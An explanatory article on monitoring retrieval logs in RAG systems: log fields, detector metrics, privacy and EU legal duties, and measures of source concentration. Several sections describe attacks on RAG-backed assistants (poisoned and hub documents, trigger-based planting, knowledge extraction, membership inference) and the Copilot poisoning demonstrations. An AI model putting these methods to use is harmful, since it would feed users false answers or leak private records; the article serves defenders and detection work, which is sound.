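# Monitoring retrieval logs in RAG systems for unusual queries and dominant sources

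## How retrieval works and how it can be manipulated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. Companies use RAG so that a chatbot can answer from internal files, product manuals or recent news that were not in the model's training data. An administrator can change the answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model. This is also a security risk, because anyone who can add documents can influence what the model writes. Anyone who can query the system may also be able to copy the documents out of it.

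A RAG system can keep a retrieval log that records each query, the pieces of text the system returned for it, and their ranks and scores. Monitoring the log means searching it for patterns that ordinary use rarely produces, such as one document appearing in the results for hundreds of unrelated questions.

### From query to answer

Before a RAG system can answer questions, it cuts every document into chunks, the pieces that it indexes and retrieves. In OpenAI's file-search tool, a chunk is 800 tokens long by default, or roughly a page of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next one, so most sentences appear in two chunks. When an employee asks a company assistant how much parental leave she can take, a legitimate staff handbook can therefore fill several places in the result list with nearly the same text.

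An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (256 of them in OpenAI's default) that works as a position in space. Texts of similar meaning lie close together. The same model embeds the employee's question, and the system compares the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles; for the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole step as

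R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Here q is the query, D is the store of N documents, E is the embedding model and σ is the similarity measure. The result R contains the k highest-scoring items, called the top-k. In practice these items are usually chunks, and k is small.

Comparing the question with every chunk takes too long in a large store, so many systems use an approximate search. The sample settings in Microsoft's *Create an index for agentic retrieval in Azure AI Search* combine cosine similarity with HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), an algorithm that links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links towards the query. HNSW is fast but sometimes misses a close match, so a chunk's absence from the results does not by itself prove that it was a poor match.

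Commercial products add further steps. OpenAI's tool rewrites the user's question, splits a complicated one into several searches, and runs a keyword search alongside the semantic one. A second model then reranks the results, scoring a longer list of candidates again and passing on only the best. In the cost example in Microsoft's *agentic retrieval overview*, a language model breaks each question into three subqueries on average, and the system reranks up to 50 chunks for each, so 2,000 questions produce 6,000 queries and up to 300,000 scored chunks. The log may therefore show three queries for the employee's one question, none of them in her words. A chunk that scored well in the first search may also have been dropped during reranking and never reached the model that writes the answer.

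Finally, the system assembles a prompt from the question, the remaining chunks and standing instructions P, and the language model F writes the answer: y = F(q, R(q, D), P). OpenAI's tool puts at most 20 chunks into the prompt by default. Each search result includes, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the chunk's text, its similarity score and its source file, and these are most of what a basic retrieval log needs.

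### Changing the documents, or working through the questions

Someone without access to the models can still change two terms in these formulas, the store D and the query q. Most published attacks start from one or the other. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 of them by where they begin. In 42, the attacker plants or alters stored content, and in 16, the attacker tries to extract private content from the store. The other six begin elsewhere, for example by tampering with the retriever. These are counts of research papers, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a working system.

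A poisoned document is one that someone has planted or altered to change the system's answers. An attacker who cannot predict what people will ask wants the document to be retrieved as often as possible. If this succeeds, one of the document's chunks becomes a hub, meaning that it appears in the top-k results for an unusually large share of varied queries. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* that hubs appear for 20–50% or more of queries, compared with 2–5% for normal documents. Some hubs arise without an attacker.

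Other attackers target a single question or topic. Tran and colleagues also describe planted documents that are retrieved only when a query contains a particular trigger. Such targeted documents are much harder for a monitor to detect, because each may appear in a dozen result lists a month, all on the subject it claims to cover, just as a genuine specialist document would. However, Tran and colleagues point out a trade-off between broad coverage and precise control over particular answers, so an attacker who wants both has a harder job.

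Attackers can manipulate retrieval through their queries without changing the documents. In an extraction attack, someone sends a series of queries meant to copy out the private contents of the store, such as healthcare conversations or internal email. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) models this as a series of rounds, with one query per round and all the answers pooled at the end. Each query may look ordinary, but together they retrieve far more distinct chunks than the account owner's work would explain. An extraction attack on one known record or topic doesn't show this pattern, because it retrieves few chunks and the volume looks normal.

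Membership inference has a narrower aim. The attacker already has all or much of a document and wants to know whether the store contains it. The answer alone can be damaging. If a clinic's store contains a letter about a named person, that person is probably a patient there. Some of these attacks use queries that closely resemble the document, which should then score far above the second-best match if it is in the store. This gap doesn't appear when the document is absent, so the attack is easiest to see in the logs when the attacker has confirmed that the document is there.

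| Manipulation | Trace in the retrieval log | Harmless cause of the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document with broad reach | One chunk appears in too many result lists, for unrelated questions | A general page, such as a glossary or a list of contacts |
| Poisoned document for chosen questions | One chunk appears only for a narrow topic, usually near the top | A specialist document |
| Membership inference | One query matches a single record far more closely than any other | A user pastes in a sentence to find the file it came from |
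| Extraction attack | One account touches too much of the store | An auditor, or a new employee reading widely |

Researchers have manipulated Copilot, Microsoft's widely sold assistant for office software, through the documents it retrieves. *RAG Poisoning*, published by the security firm Zenity Labs in August 2024, showed that one shared file could make Copilot give a false name for Microsoft's next chief executive to a colleague who had never opened the file. The *ConfusedPilot* project page, by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Symmetry Systems, describes a planted document that stopped Copilot from using correct documents in its answers. This effect could persist even after someone deleted the planted document.

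Both are demonstrations under conditions the researchers set up, and neither measures how often such an attack would work. The full *ConfusedPilot* paper (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also describes a failed first attempt that used a plain false sales report. Copilot retrieved the false report but presented it next to the genuine one, with links to both, which would presumably have made a reader suspicious. A poisoned document therefore has to be retrieved to work, but retrieval alone is not enough. A log that records only which files were retrieved could look much the same for this failed attempt and for a successful one.

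### What the log adds to other defences

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a guidance page from a software security non-profit, treats access control, validation of incoming documents and retrieval logging as separate measures. A company that has the first two may reasonably ask why it also needs logging.

Access control decides who may read or write what. The attacker in the Copilot demonstrations was an employee with the ordinary right to share a file, so the attack broke no access rule. Tighter permissions would reduce the number of people who can do this, but ConfusedPilot warns that a perfect hierarchy of permissions is very hard to build in a working company. Extraction raises a similar difficulty. If an account has the right to read a collection, access control will approve its five-thousandth query on the same grounds as its first, so extraction becomes visible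 only when someone counts the queries.

Content checks examine each document by itself, often before any query has retrieved it. They work best when malicious text looks odd. Xu and colleagues find that recent poisoned documents are fluent and fit in with the rest of the store, while many filters still look for abnormal text. They recommend that defences rely on where a document came from, how it behaves across many queries, or how much it influences the answer. A retrieval log directly shows how documents behave across queries, and it can help establish where they came from if it records the origin of each chunk.

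Few defences of this sort exist. In the same survey, 31 of the 64 attacks are meant to affect many future queries or to target records unknown in advance, but only two of the 56 defences protect against such attacks. Much of the published evidence on defences therefore concerns single queries that the experimenters chose beforehand, and it may not apply to a stream of real queries.

Log monitoring also depends on other checks. The log has no information about how a document is retrieved until a query retrieves it, and by then a user may already have read a false answer. A check on incoming documents can act earlier. Ranks and scores also don't show whether a text is true, so when a chunk has an odd retrieval pattern, somebody still has to read it and find out who added it.

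### Counting a detector's mistakes

Since every trace in the table above has a harmless cause, any detector that looks for these traces will sometimes be wrong. Researchers describe its errors with a few standard measures, all of which come from four counts. Take an invented store of 10,000 chunks, 20 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 118 chunks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
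| Poisoned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: 100 of 9,980, or 1.0%.
- Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly malicious: 18 of 118, or 15%.

About 85% of the alerts are false, even though the false-positive rate is 1%. Only 0.2% of the chunks were poisoned, so the 1% of harmless chunks that are flagged outnumber all the poisoned ones.

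Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold, so the counts depend on where the operator sets the threshold. If a stricter setting flags 12 of the poisoned chunks and 10 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 55% and the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, but recall drops to 60%. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the results for all thresholds, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical one. The two settings here are two points on the same curve.

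AUC, the area under that curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often report AUC because it does not depend on a particular threshold, but for rare attacks it can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose that in the same store every poisoned chunk scores above 99% of the harmless chunks and below the remaining 1%. The AUC is 0.99, but a reviewer who starts from the highest score has to read about 100 harmless chunks before reaching the first poisoned one.

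For this reason, some authors report recall at an alert budget, the fixed number or share of items that reviewers can inspect. Habler and colleagues, for example, report 90% recall at a budget of 0.2% in their tests on hubs. In a store of 10,000 chunks, that budget allows 20 alerts. This figure is more practical than AUC, but it doesn't measure precision either. If the store contains only two poisoned chunks, at least 18 of the 20 alerts will be false.

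## What a retrieval log must record

A log that holds only the question, the retrieved text and the similarity scores is often enough to explain why one answer went wrong. Detecting manipulation requires more fields, because a monitor has to count the same chunks, sources and accounts consistently for weeks. The operator has to choose those fields in advance, because nobody can later recover details that the system didn't record, such as the index version.

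### A record, field by field

A usable record has one entry for the query and one for each chunk the search returned. This invented example continues the case of the employee asking about parental leave.

| Query field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Account and session | u-5107, session 88c2 |
| Original question | How long can I stay home after the baby comes? |
| Rewritten query | parental leave length (query 1 of 3) |
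| Embedding model | embed-small, version 3 |
| Index version | hr-index, built 10 November 2026 |
| Filters | country = Ireland; open to all staff |

| Chunk | Source (uploading account) | Rank | Score | Reranker score | In the prompt | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook v7, chunk 412 | HR team | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| Staff handbook v7, chunk 413 | HR team | 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | Yes | No |
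| Leave FAQ v1, chunk 3 | u-2281 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits guide 2024, chunk 20 | HR team | 4 | 0.74 | 0.35 | No | No |

The leave FAQ stands out. It came third in the first search, the reranker moved it to the top, and the answer cited nothing else. Its uploader doesn't work in HR. The uploader may just be a manager who wrote a good FAQ, but a reviewer can see at once which document to read and whose account to ask about.

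Each field helps to answer a different question, and each leaves a particular blind spot if it is missing:

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did a pattern start, and how fast did the queries come? | 500 queries in an hour look like 500 in a month |
| Account and session | Did one user work through the store? | An extraction attack blends into everyone else's traffic |
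| Original question | What did the user type? | Rewriting can hide a pasted passage from a private record |
| Rewritten query | Why did the search return these chunks? | A strange result has no visible cause |
| Embedding model and index version | Did the system change, or did the documents? | A re-indexing looks like an attack |
| Filters | Which chunks could the search have returned? | A restricted chunk's reach looks too small |
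| Chunk and source identifiers | Is a chunk a hub? Does one source dominate? | Ten planted documents from one account look unrelated |
| Rank and score | Did one chunk match far more closely than the rest? | Membership inference leaves no trace |
| Reranker score | Which stage promoted the chunk? | Text that exploits the reranker looks like a good match |
| In the prompt | Could the chunk have affected the answer? | Counts include chunks that the model never received |
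| Cited | Did the answer credit the chunk? | A planted document that the answer ignored looks like one that it repeated |

A citation shows which chunk the answer credits, and that is not always the chunk that influenced it.

A missing index version probably causes the largest false alarms. Suppose a company replaces its embedding model overnight and re-indexes the whole store. The next morning, typical top scores have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, and chunks that nobody retrieved last week appear in hundreds of result lists. A monitor that compares this week with last week will flag both changes, and a reviewer who has only the log can't tell the upgrade from a mass poisoning. If every record includes the index version, the monitor can compare queries within one version and start a new baseline for the next. The operator can also run a fixed set of old queries against both indexes before switching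 to see how much change to expect.

However, a re-indexing isn't enough reason to dismiss every alert, because altered documents also become searchable then. Somebody should be able to account for every difference between the lists of documents before and after it.

Chunk identifiers must also refer to the same chunks after re-indexing. If the system renumbers its chunks each time, chunk 412 may be about parental leave in October and about parking in November. An identifier built from the document, its version and the chunk's position avoids this. Storing a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes whenever the text does, also helps. If someone alters a document and later restores it, a fingerprint logged in between won't match the current text, which shows that the model received a different version.

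Filters change the denominator of the hub rate. A chunk that appears for 40 of 1,000 queries has a hub rate of 4%, which is unremarkable. But if only Irish staff can access it, and they sent 50 of those queries, it appeared for 80% of the queries that could have retrieved it. Query rewriting can also distort the rate. When the system turns one question into three subqueries, a chunk that matches all three is counted three times unless the subqueries share a question identifier.

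The log should also include failed and empty searches. When someone tests whether a record is in the store and it isn't, weak matches or an empty list may be the only evidence of the attempt. Space is rarely a good reason to leave out candidates that the reranker rejected. The 300,000 scored chunks in Microsoft's example of 2,000 questions would take about 30 megabytes if the log used 100 bytes for each, storing identifiers instead of the full text.

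### The record of who changed the documents

A reviewer needs a second log, of changes to the documents, to find out when the leave FAQ entered the store and whether account u-2281 normally edits HR documents. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, version 1.3, recommends logging and auditing such changes and treating the data in a RAG store as sensitive.

Each entry should give the time, the account, the action (add, alter or delete), the document's identifier, the fingerprints of the old and new text, the file's source, and the first index version that contains the change. An operator can then join this log to the retrieval log by document identifier and version. In the example, the joined logs might show that u-2281 added the FAQ on the evening of 9 November, that it was the account's first upload, and that the FAQ appeared for 60 questions in its first two days. The operator can also list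 every document less than a week old that already appears for many unrelated questions.

The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule for changes of this kind, called *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*. It covers the knowledge bases, or document stores for RAG, in Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building on language models. Every five minutes the rule searches CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services, for eight kinds of successful change, including adding or deleting documents directly, starting an ingestion job (a bulk import), and altering the data source from which the knowledge base takes its files. The rule raises an alert the first time an identity makes one of these changes within a set period of history.

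The rule produces few alerts because it looks only for first-time activity. An automated job that imports files every night should trigger it once and not again while its earlier runs remain in the history. A salesperson's account triggers it the first time it touches the knowledge base. Elastic expects false positives from planned content updates and automated deployments, and tells reviewers to look for a matching change request and check that the company owns the data source.

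The rule misses malicious changes from accounts that edit documents regularly. If an attacker takes over the content manager's account, or is the content manager, the change is not that account's first. For bulk imports, the CloudTrail entry identifies whatever started the import, often a scheduled job. The person who put a false file in the shared folder appears only in the folder's own log. *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters*, a guide from the security vendor Versa Networks, suggests checking that log for accounts that suddenly upload many documents. That check would not have caught the Zenity Labs demonstration on Copilot, which needed only one shared file.

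By default, the rule also misses direct additions and deletions of documents, because CloudTrail classifies them as "data events" and doesn't record those until the customer turns them on. Elastic describes these direct operations as the main route for poisoning.

### What standards require and what services log

OWASP recommends "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities" in its 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, but doesn't specify which fields to log. Nobody can alter an immutable record once the system has written it, which matters if the suspect is an administrator. A new edition of OWASP's list, OWASP (2026), appeared on 3 August 2026, and vendors disagree about how much the entry changed. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it fell from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged. Versa Networks reports that it grew to cover poisoning of rerankers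 and embedding inversion, which means recovering a text from its vector, though the 2025 entry already lists embedding inversion.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data, is more specific. It calls the record of one operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the text that the project published in spring 2026, defines a retrieval span with ten fields:

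| Requirement level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always required | Name of the operation |
| Required under stated conditions | Data source, provider, model, error type, server port |
| Recommended | Number of results requested (top-k), server address |
| Optional | Query text; retrieved documents, each with an identifier and a score |

Retrieval monitoring depends most on the question and the retrieved documents, but both are optional fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions, so a tool can follow the conventions and record neither. OpenTelemetry warns that the query text may contain sensitive information, which is a reason to make it optional.

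The span has no standard field for the account, filters, index version or reranker score, or for whether a chunk reached the prompt. Its data source field identifies a whole database, website or document collection, so it can't show which uploader is responsible for a chunk. Operators can add their own fields. For example, OpenTelemetry defines a conversation identifier for language model calls and allows developers to copy it to other spans, which would group a user's searches by session.

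Some tools may not produce a retrieval span. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the span as new in version 1.40 of the conventions, and OpenTelemetry says existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old output by default. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August.

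Monitoring systems often keep only a random sample of spans to save money. This has little effect on hub rates, because a chunk that appears for 30% of all queries will appear for about 30% of the queries in a one-in-ten sample. But if an account retrieved 3,000 different chunks once each, the sample will contain only about 300 of them, so an extraction attack will look about a tenth of its real size.

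AWS's default records contain too little information for this kind of monitoring. According to AWS's *Observability for managed knowledge bases*, customers get counts of requests, errors and throttled calls at no additional charge. These counts would show a sudden flood of queries, but not which chunks were retrieved. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that customers have to turn on logging for Retrieve and RetrieveAndGenerate, the calls that query a knowledge base. Both are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default and AWS charges extra for, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Customers can limit the cost by selecting only events from their knowledge bases, and AWS gives the commands for this and for counting retrieval calls. The response to each call contains the chunks and their scores, so the application that receives it is the most reliable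 place to log them.

### What the queries reveal about people

An employee who asks whether the company can dismiss her during sick leave for depression has put health information into the log. Removing her name may not be enough to hide her identity. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of user names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches.

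Logs can also expose information by accident. *Securing Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud* (2026), by ISC2, an association of security professionals, describes a customer project in which verbose logging during early testing exposed more than the team intended. The team removed sensitive prompts and responses from the logs but kept a record of all access, so they could still trace a request from the user interface through retrieval to the answer.

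Storing the query's embedding instead of its words is not safe. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, part of the financial-industry group's AI risk framework, warns that attackers can recover sensitive information from embeddings even though people can't read them directly. Versa Networks cites Vec2Text, a method that reconstructed 92% of the original text from embeddings of 32-token passages, and many chatbot questions are no longer than that.

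Operators can reduce the risk in several ways, and each affects the statistics differently:

| Measure | What still works | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing account names with a secret key | Counts per account, hub rates, scores | Links between periods with different keys |
| Hashing the query text | Hub rates, scores, exact repeats of a query | Any comparison of wording or meaning |
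| Cutting each result list to the top 3 | Counts of the highest-ranked chunks | Hubs that usually rank lower |
| Rounding times to the day | Daily totals | Bursts and the order of queries |
| Limiting who can read the log | Everything | Nothing, but a leak exposes the full record |
| Deleting records after 30 days | Everything within the 30 days | Slow attacks and seasonal patterns |

A hash function turns a text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. This works well for account names, because a monitor only needs to know that two queries came from the same account. But a plain hash of an account name is easy to reverse. If a company has 50,000 staff numbers, anyone with the log can quickly hash them all and look for matches. Mixing in a secret key held by a separate team prevents this. Hashing works badly for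 queries. "Parental leave" and "parental leave?" get unrelated codes, so a monitor can't tell whether the questions behind a hub were about different subjects.

Truncating the list of logged results can hide a dominant source. Suppose a chunk appears in the top ten for 300 of 1,000 queries but in the top three for only 20 of them. If the log keeps only three results per query, the chunk's measured hub rate is 2% instead of 30%. Rounding scores can also hide the gap that would reveal membership inference. If the best match scores 0.94 and the next 0.86, both become 0.9 at one decimal place. Cutting off the end of a query may not protect anyone's identity, since the name could be in the first few words.

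Restricting access to the log should probably be the first privacy measure, because it leaves every statistic intact. Reviewers can work with counts and open a query's text only when they need it to investigate an alert, and the system can record each such access in a separate log. This protects against curious colleagues, but not against an intruder who steals the whole log.

Short retention limits the damage from such a theft but misses attackers who work slowly. An account that retrieves 40 new chunks a day retrieves 3,600 in 90 days, or 36% of a store of 10,000. A log that keeps 14 days of records never contains more than 560 of them. Daily totals don't solve this, because they don't distinguish new chunks from repeated ones. The operator would have to keep a running list of the chunks each hashed account has retrieved.

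A reasonable compromise is to split the record. The operator can keep the text of queries for 30 days under tightly restricted access, and keep hashed accounts, chunk identifiers, ranks and scores for longer. If the system gives each query a broad topic label before the text expires, the monitor can still check whether a hub's queries were unrelated. The longer-lived records need protection too, because a record showing that one account retrieved the grievance procedure and a settlement template reveals nearly as much as the queries would. OWASP's call for immutable logs is compatible with deletion, as long as the storage blocks changes until a set date and then erases the record.

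### Legal duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that can identify people. Article 5 limits personal data to what is "necessary in relation to the purposes" for which an organisation processes it. It also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require, though it doesn't set a number of days. An operator therefore has to justify each field and each retention period. Replacing names with keyed hashes, a form of pseudonymisation, helps, but the GDPR still treats the data as personal because the key can reconnect a record to a person.

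The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act sets out minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a RAG system has to work out which events to record. A RAG system that screens job applications will generally be classed as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act covers recruitment, but an ordinary staff assistant usually will not.

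These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to the law firm Garrigues. In December 2026, a company that screens applicants with a RAG system already has to limit the personal data in its logs, but the AI Act does not yet require it to keep those logs for six months.

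## Measuring how far one source dominates

Single-source dominance means that one source accounts for a far larger share of the retrieved or cited material than it normally does for those queries. A source's share is easy to calculate from the retrieval log, but its normal share is harder to determine because a few sources account for much of the material even in healthy systems.

### Slot share and reach

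A top-k list has k slots. A source's slot share is the fraction of slots it fills across all the lists. Its reach is the share of queries for which it fills at least one slot, so the reach of a single chunk is its hub rate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines the same two measures for citations in AI search engines, under the names citation share and citation prevalence.

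Slot share can mislead when it is the only measure. Compare two systems that each answer 1,000 queries with five slots per query:

| System | Most frequent source | Slots filled | Slot share | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A glossary that fills one slot for every query | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 100% |
| B | A travel policy that fills all five slots for 200 queries | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 20% |

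The glossary could influence every answer in system A, although each answer also has four other chunks to draw on. The travel policy affects only a fifth of the answers in system B, but nothing else in those 200 prompts can contradict it. A simple formula connects the two measures:

slot share = reach × (average slots filled per query reached) / k

For the glossary this is 1 × 1/5, and for the travel policy it is 0.2 × 5/5.

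The gap between slot share and reach can be larger when lists are longer. In Sielinski's data, the median Gemini answer had 36 to 40 citations, depending on the topic. If every answer had 40 citations, a website cited once in each would have a share of 2.5% and a reach of 100%.

### Putting all the shares into one number

Slot share and reach describe one source. To describe a whole system, researchers use indexes that combine the shares of all its sources. If pᵢ is the slot share of source i, xᵢ is the number of slots it fills, x̄ is the average of these numbers and n is the number of sources, then:

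- Herfindahl index = Σ pᵢ²
- Effective number of sources = 1 / Σ pᵢ²
- Shannon entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- Gini coefficient = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge company mergers, is the probability that two randomly picked slots belong to the same source (the same slot can be picked twice). The effective number of sources is the number of equally large sources that would give the same index. Shannon entropy, H, measures how uncertain someone would be about which source fills a randomly picked slot, and e^H is another version of the effective number. The Gini coefficient compares every pair of sources. It is 0 if all sources fill the same number of slots and close to 1 if one of many sources fills nearly all the slots.

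Suppose 100 sources each hold 1% of the slots. Later, one source holds 30%, 70 others still hold 1% each, and the remaining 29 no longer appear in the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 0.01 | 0.097 |
| Effective number, from the Herfindahl index | 100 | 10.3 |
| Shannon entropy | 4.61 | 3.58 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 100 | 36 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.29 |

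The new Herfindahl index is 0.30² + 70 × 0.01² = 0.09 + 0.007 = 0.097. The large source accounts for 93% of it, so the effective number of sources falls to about 10 even though 71 still appear. The effective number calculated from entropy is higher, at 36, because entropy gives small sources more weight. The Herfindahl index is therefore better for noticing one very large source.

For the same log, the Gini coefficient depends on which sources the operator includes. It is 0.29 for the 71 sources that still appear, 0.49 when the 29 that disappeared are included, and 0.95 if the store contains 1,000 sources and all are counted. Adding sources without slots doesn't change the Herfindahl index or entropy. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) notes that other inequality measures generally agree with the Gini coefficient about which retrieval system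 is least biased. This agreement is reassuring when comparing systems on the same documents, but a working store constantly gains and loses documents.

The effective number is also limited because it can't exceed the number of slots. A topic with four queries of five slots each can have at most 20 effective sources, however varied its documents are.

None of these indexes accounts for reach. If 400 other documents share the remaining slots evenly in system A, its effective number is 24, which looks healthy even though the glossary reaches every query. A monitor should therefore rank individual sources by both slot share and reach, and use the indexes only to follow the system as a whole.

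### Why some concentration is normal

Researchers in information retrieval were studying uneven access to documents long before RAG. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, introduced a measure of how easily a system's users can reach each document. Its usual form is

r(d) = Σ_q o_q · f(k_dq, c)

Here o_q is the weight of query q, and k_dq is the rank of document d for that query. The function f is 1 if the rank is within a cut-off c and 0 otherwise. If all queries have equal weights that add up to 1, r(d) is the document's reach, meaning the share of queries for which it ranks in the top c. Researchers usually use the Gini coefficient to measure how uneven these scores are.

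Popular questions are one harmless cause of unevenness. If 300 of 1,000 queries are about connecting to the office Wi-Fi, the Wi-Fi page will have a reach of about 30%. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) includes this effect by setting o_q to the number of users who issued the query. An operator can instead count each distinct question once. The Wi-Fi page then drops far down the ranking, while a document that appears for many different questions stays near the top.

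Good retrieval also favours useful documents. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, tested three retrieval methods on three collections of about 240,000 to 1 million documents, using at least 450,000 two-word queries for each collection. They varied each method's settings and compared its accuracy with how much easier relevant documents were to retrieve than irrelevant ones. Accuracy clearly rose with this gap in seven of the nine combinations of method and collection. They expect that tuning a system this way will probably increase its overall Gini coefficient. An operator who improves the search may therefore see more concentration, for example because an authoritative manual replaces old meeting notes in the results.

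Retrieval from a small store is concentrated simply because there are few documents to return. If a store has ten documents and every query returns chunks from five of them, the average reach is 50%. Duplicates also concentrate retrieval, since three editions of one handbook can fill three slots.

Embedding models also rank some documents higher regardless of the question. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, trace this to the models' training examples. The documents that people marked as relevant in those examples tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while fragments and highly technical texts often went unjudged. Valentini and colleagues scored Wikipedia paragraphs by how much they resembled the kind marked as relevant, and matched paragraphs from the top tenth with otherwise similar ones from the bottom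 tenth. A language model then wrote questions for each paragraph. Three neural retrievers found the top-tenth paragraphs substantially more easily. The gap was much smaller for BM25, an older method that matches words and isn't trained on such examples.

The three retrievers also tended to favour the same documents, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7, so switching to another embedding model may not remove the effect. In a company's document store, an introductory overview will probably fill more result slots than a technical appendix that answers the question equally well. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that the position of an item's embedding can predict, before indexing, how easy the item will be to retrieve. In principle, a monitor could use this prediction to estimate a new document's normal reach.

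### Concentration in AI search engines

AI search engines such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's web search are RAG systems that retrieve pages from the web. They display their citations, so outsiders can count them, which is rarely possible with a company's internal system. But an engine may retrieve many pages that it doesn't cite, so citation shares aren't directly comparable with slot shares.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from conversations held between March and May 2025. About 9% of them were to news outlets. The 20 most frequent outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations.

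More recent measurements cover websites of all kinds. For *Don't Measure Once* (2026), Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann put 32 German questions on consumer topics to four engines repeatedly between 24 January and 20 March 2026. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four engines and collected links to 26,266 pages on 7,675 websites. *Ask Again* (2026), from November, compares repeated answers from three engines. Their Gini coefficients vary widely:

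| Measurement | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, news outlets only | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Schulte and colleagues, average of all four engines 0.72 | – | 0.78 (AI Mode) | 0.67 | – |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 0.65 | 0.60 (Gemini) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| *Ask Again* | 0.81 | 0.76 (Gemini) | 0.58 | – |

Perplexity's coefficient ranges from 0.56 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the websites the researchers counted. A value of 0.7 by itself is therefore not a sign of manipulation.

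Similar Gini coefficients can also describe very different systems. Google's models gave a larger share of their news citations to their top 20 outlets than Perplexity's did, yet had a lower coefficient. Yang explains that Perplexity cited more outlets (1,430 against 881), and a long tail of outlets with one or two citations raises the coefficient. The effective number of outlets differs more between systems. The top-20 shares that Yang reports imply about 12 effective outlets for OpenAI, although its models cited 707, and at least 75 each for Google and Perplexity.

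Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of websites were cited only once. Most of the heavily cited websites are unsurprising. A third of the top 25's citations went to government websites, and Wikipedia was the most cited site.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI engines with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six AI engines had lower Gini coefficients than the ordinary engines, meaning they spread their citations more evenly overall, though not every difference was statistically significant. But the AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the ordinary engines listed 10.3 on their first page, so a user of an AI engine could see fewer sources for each question.

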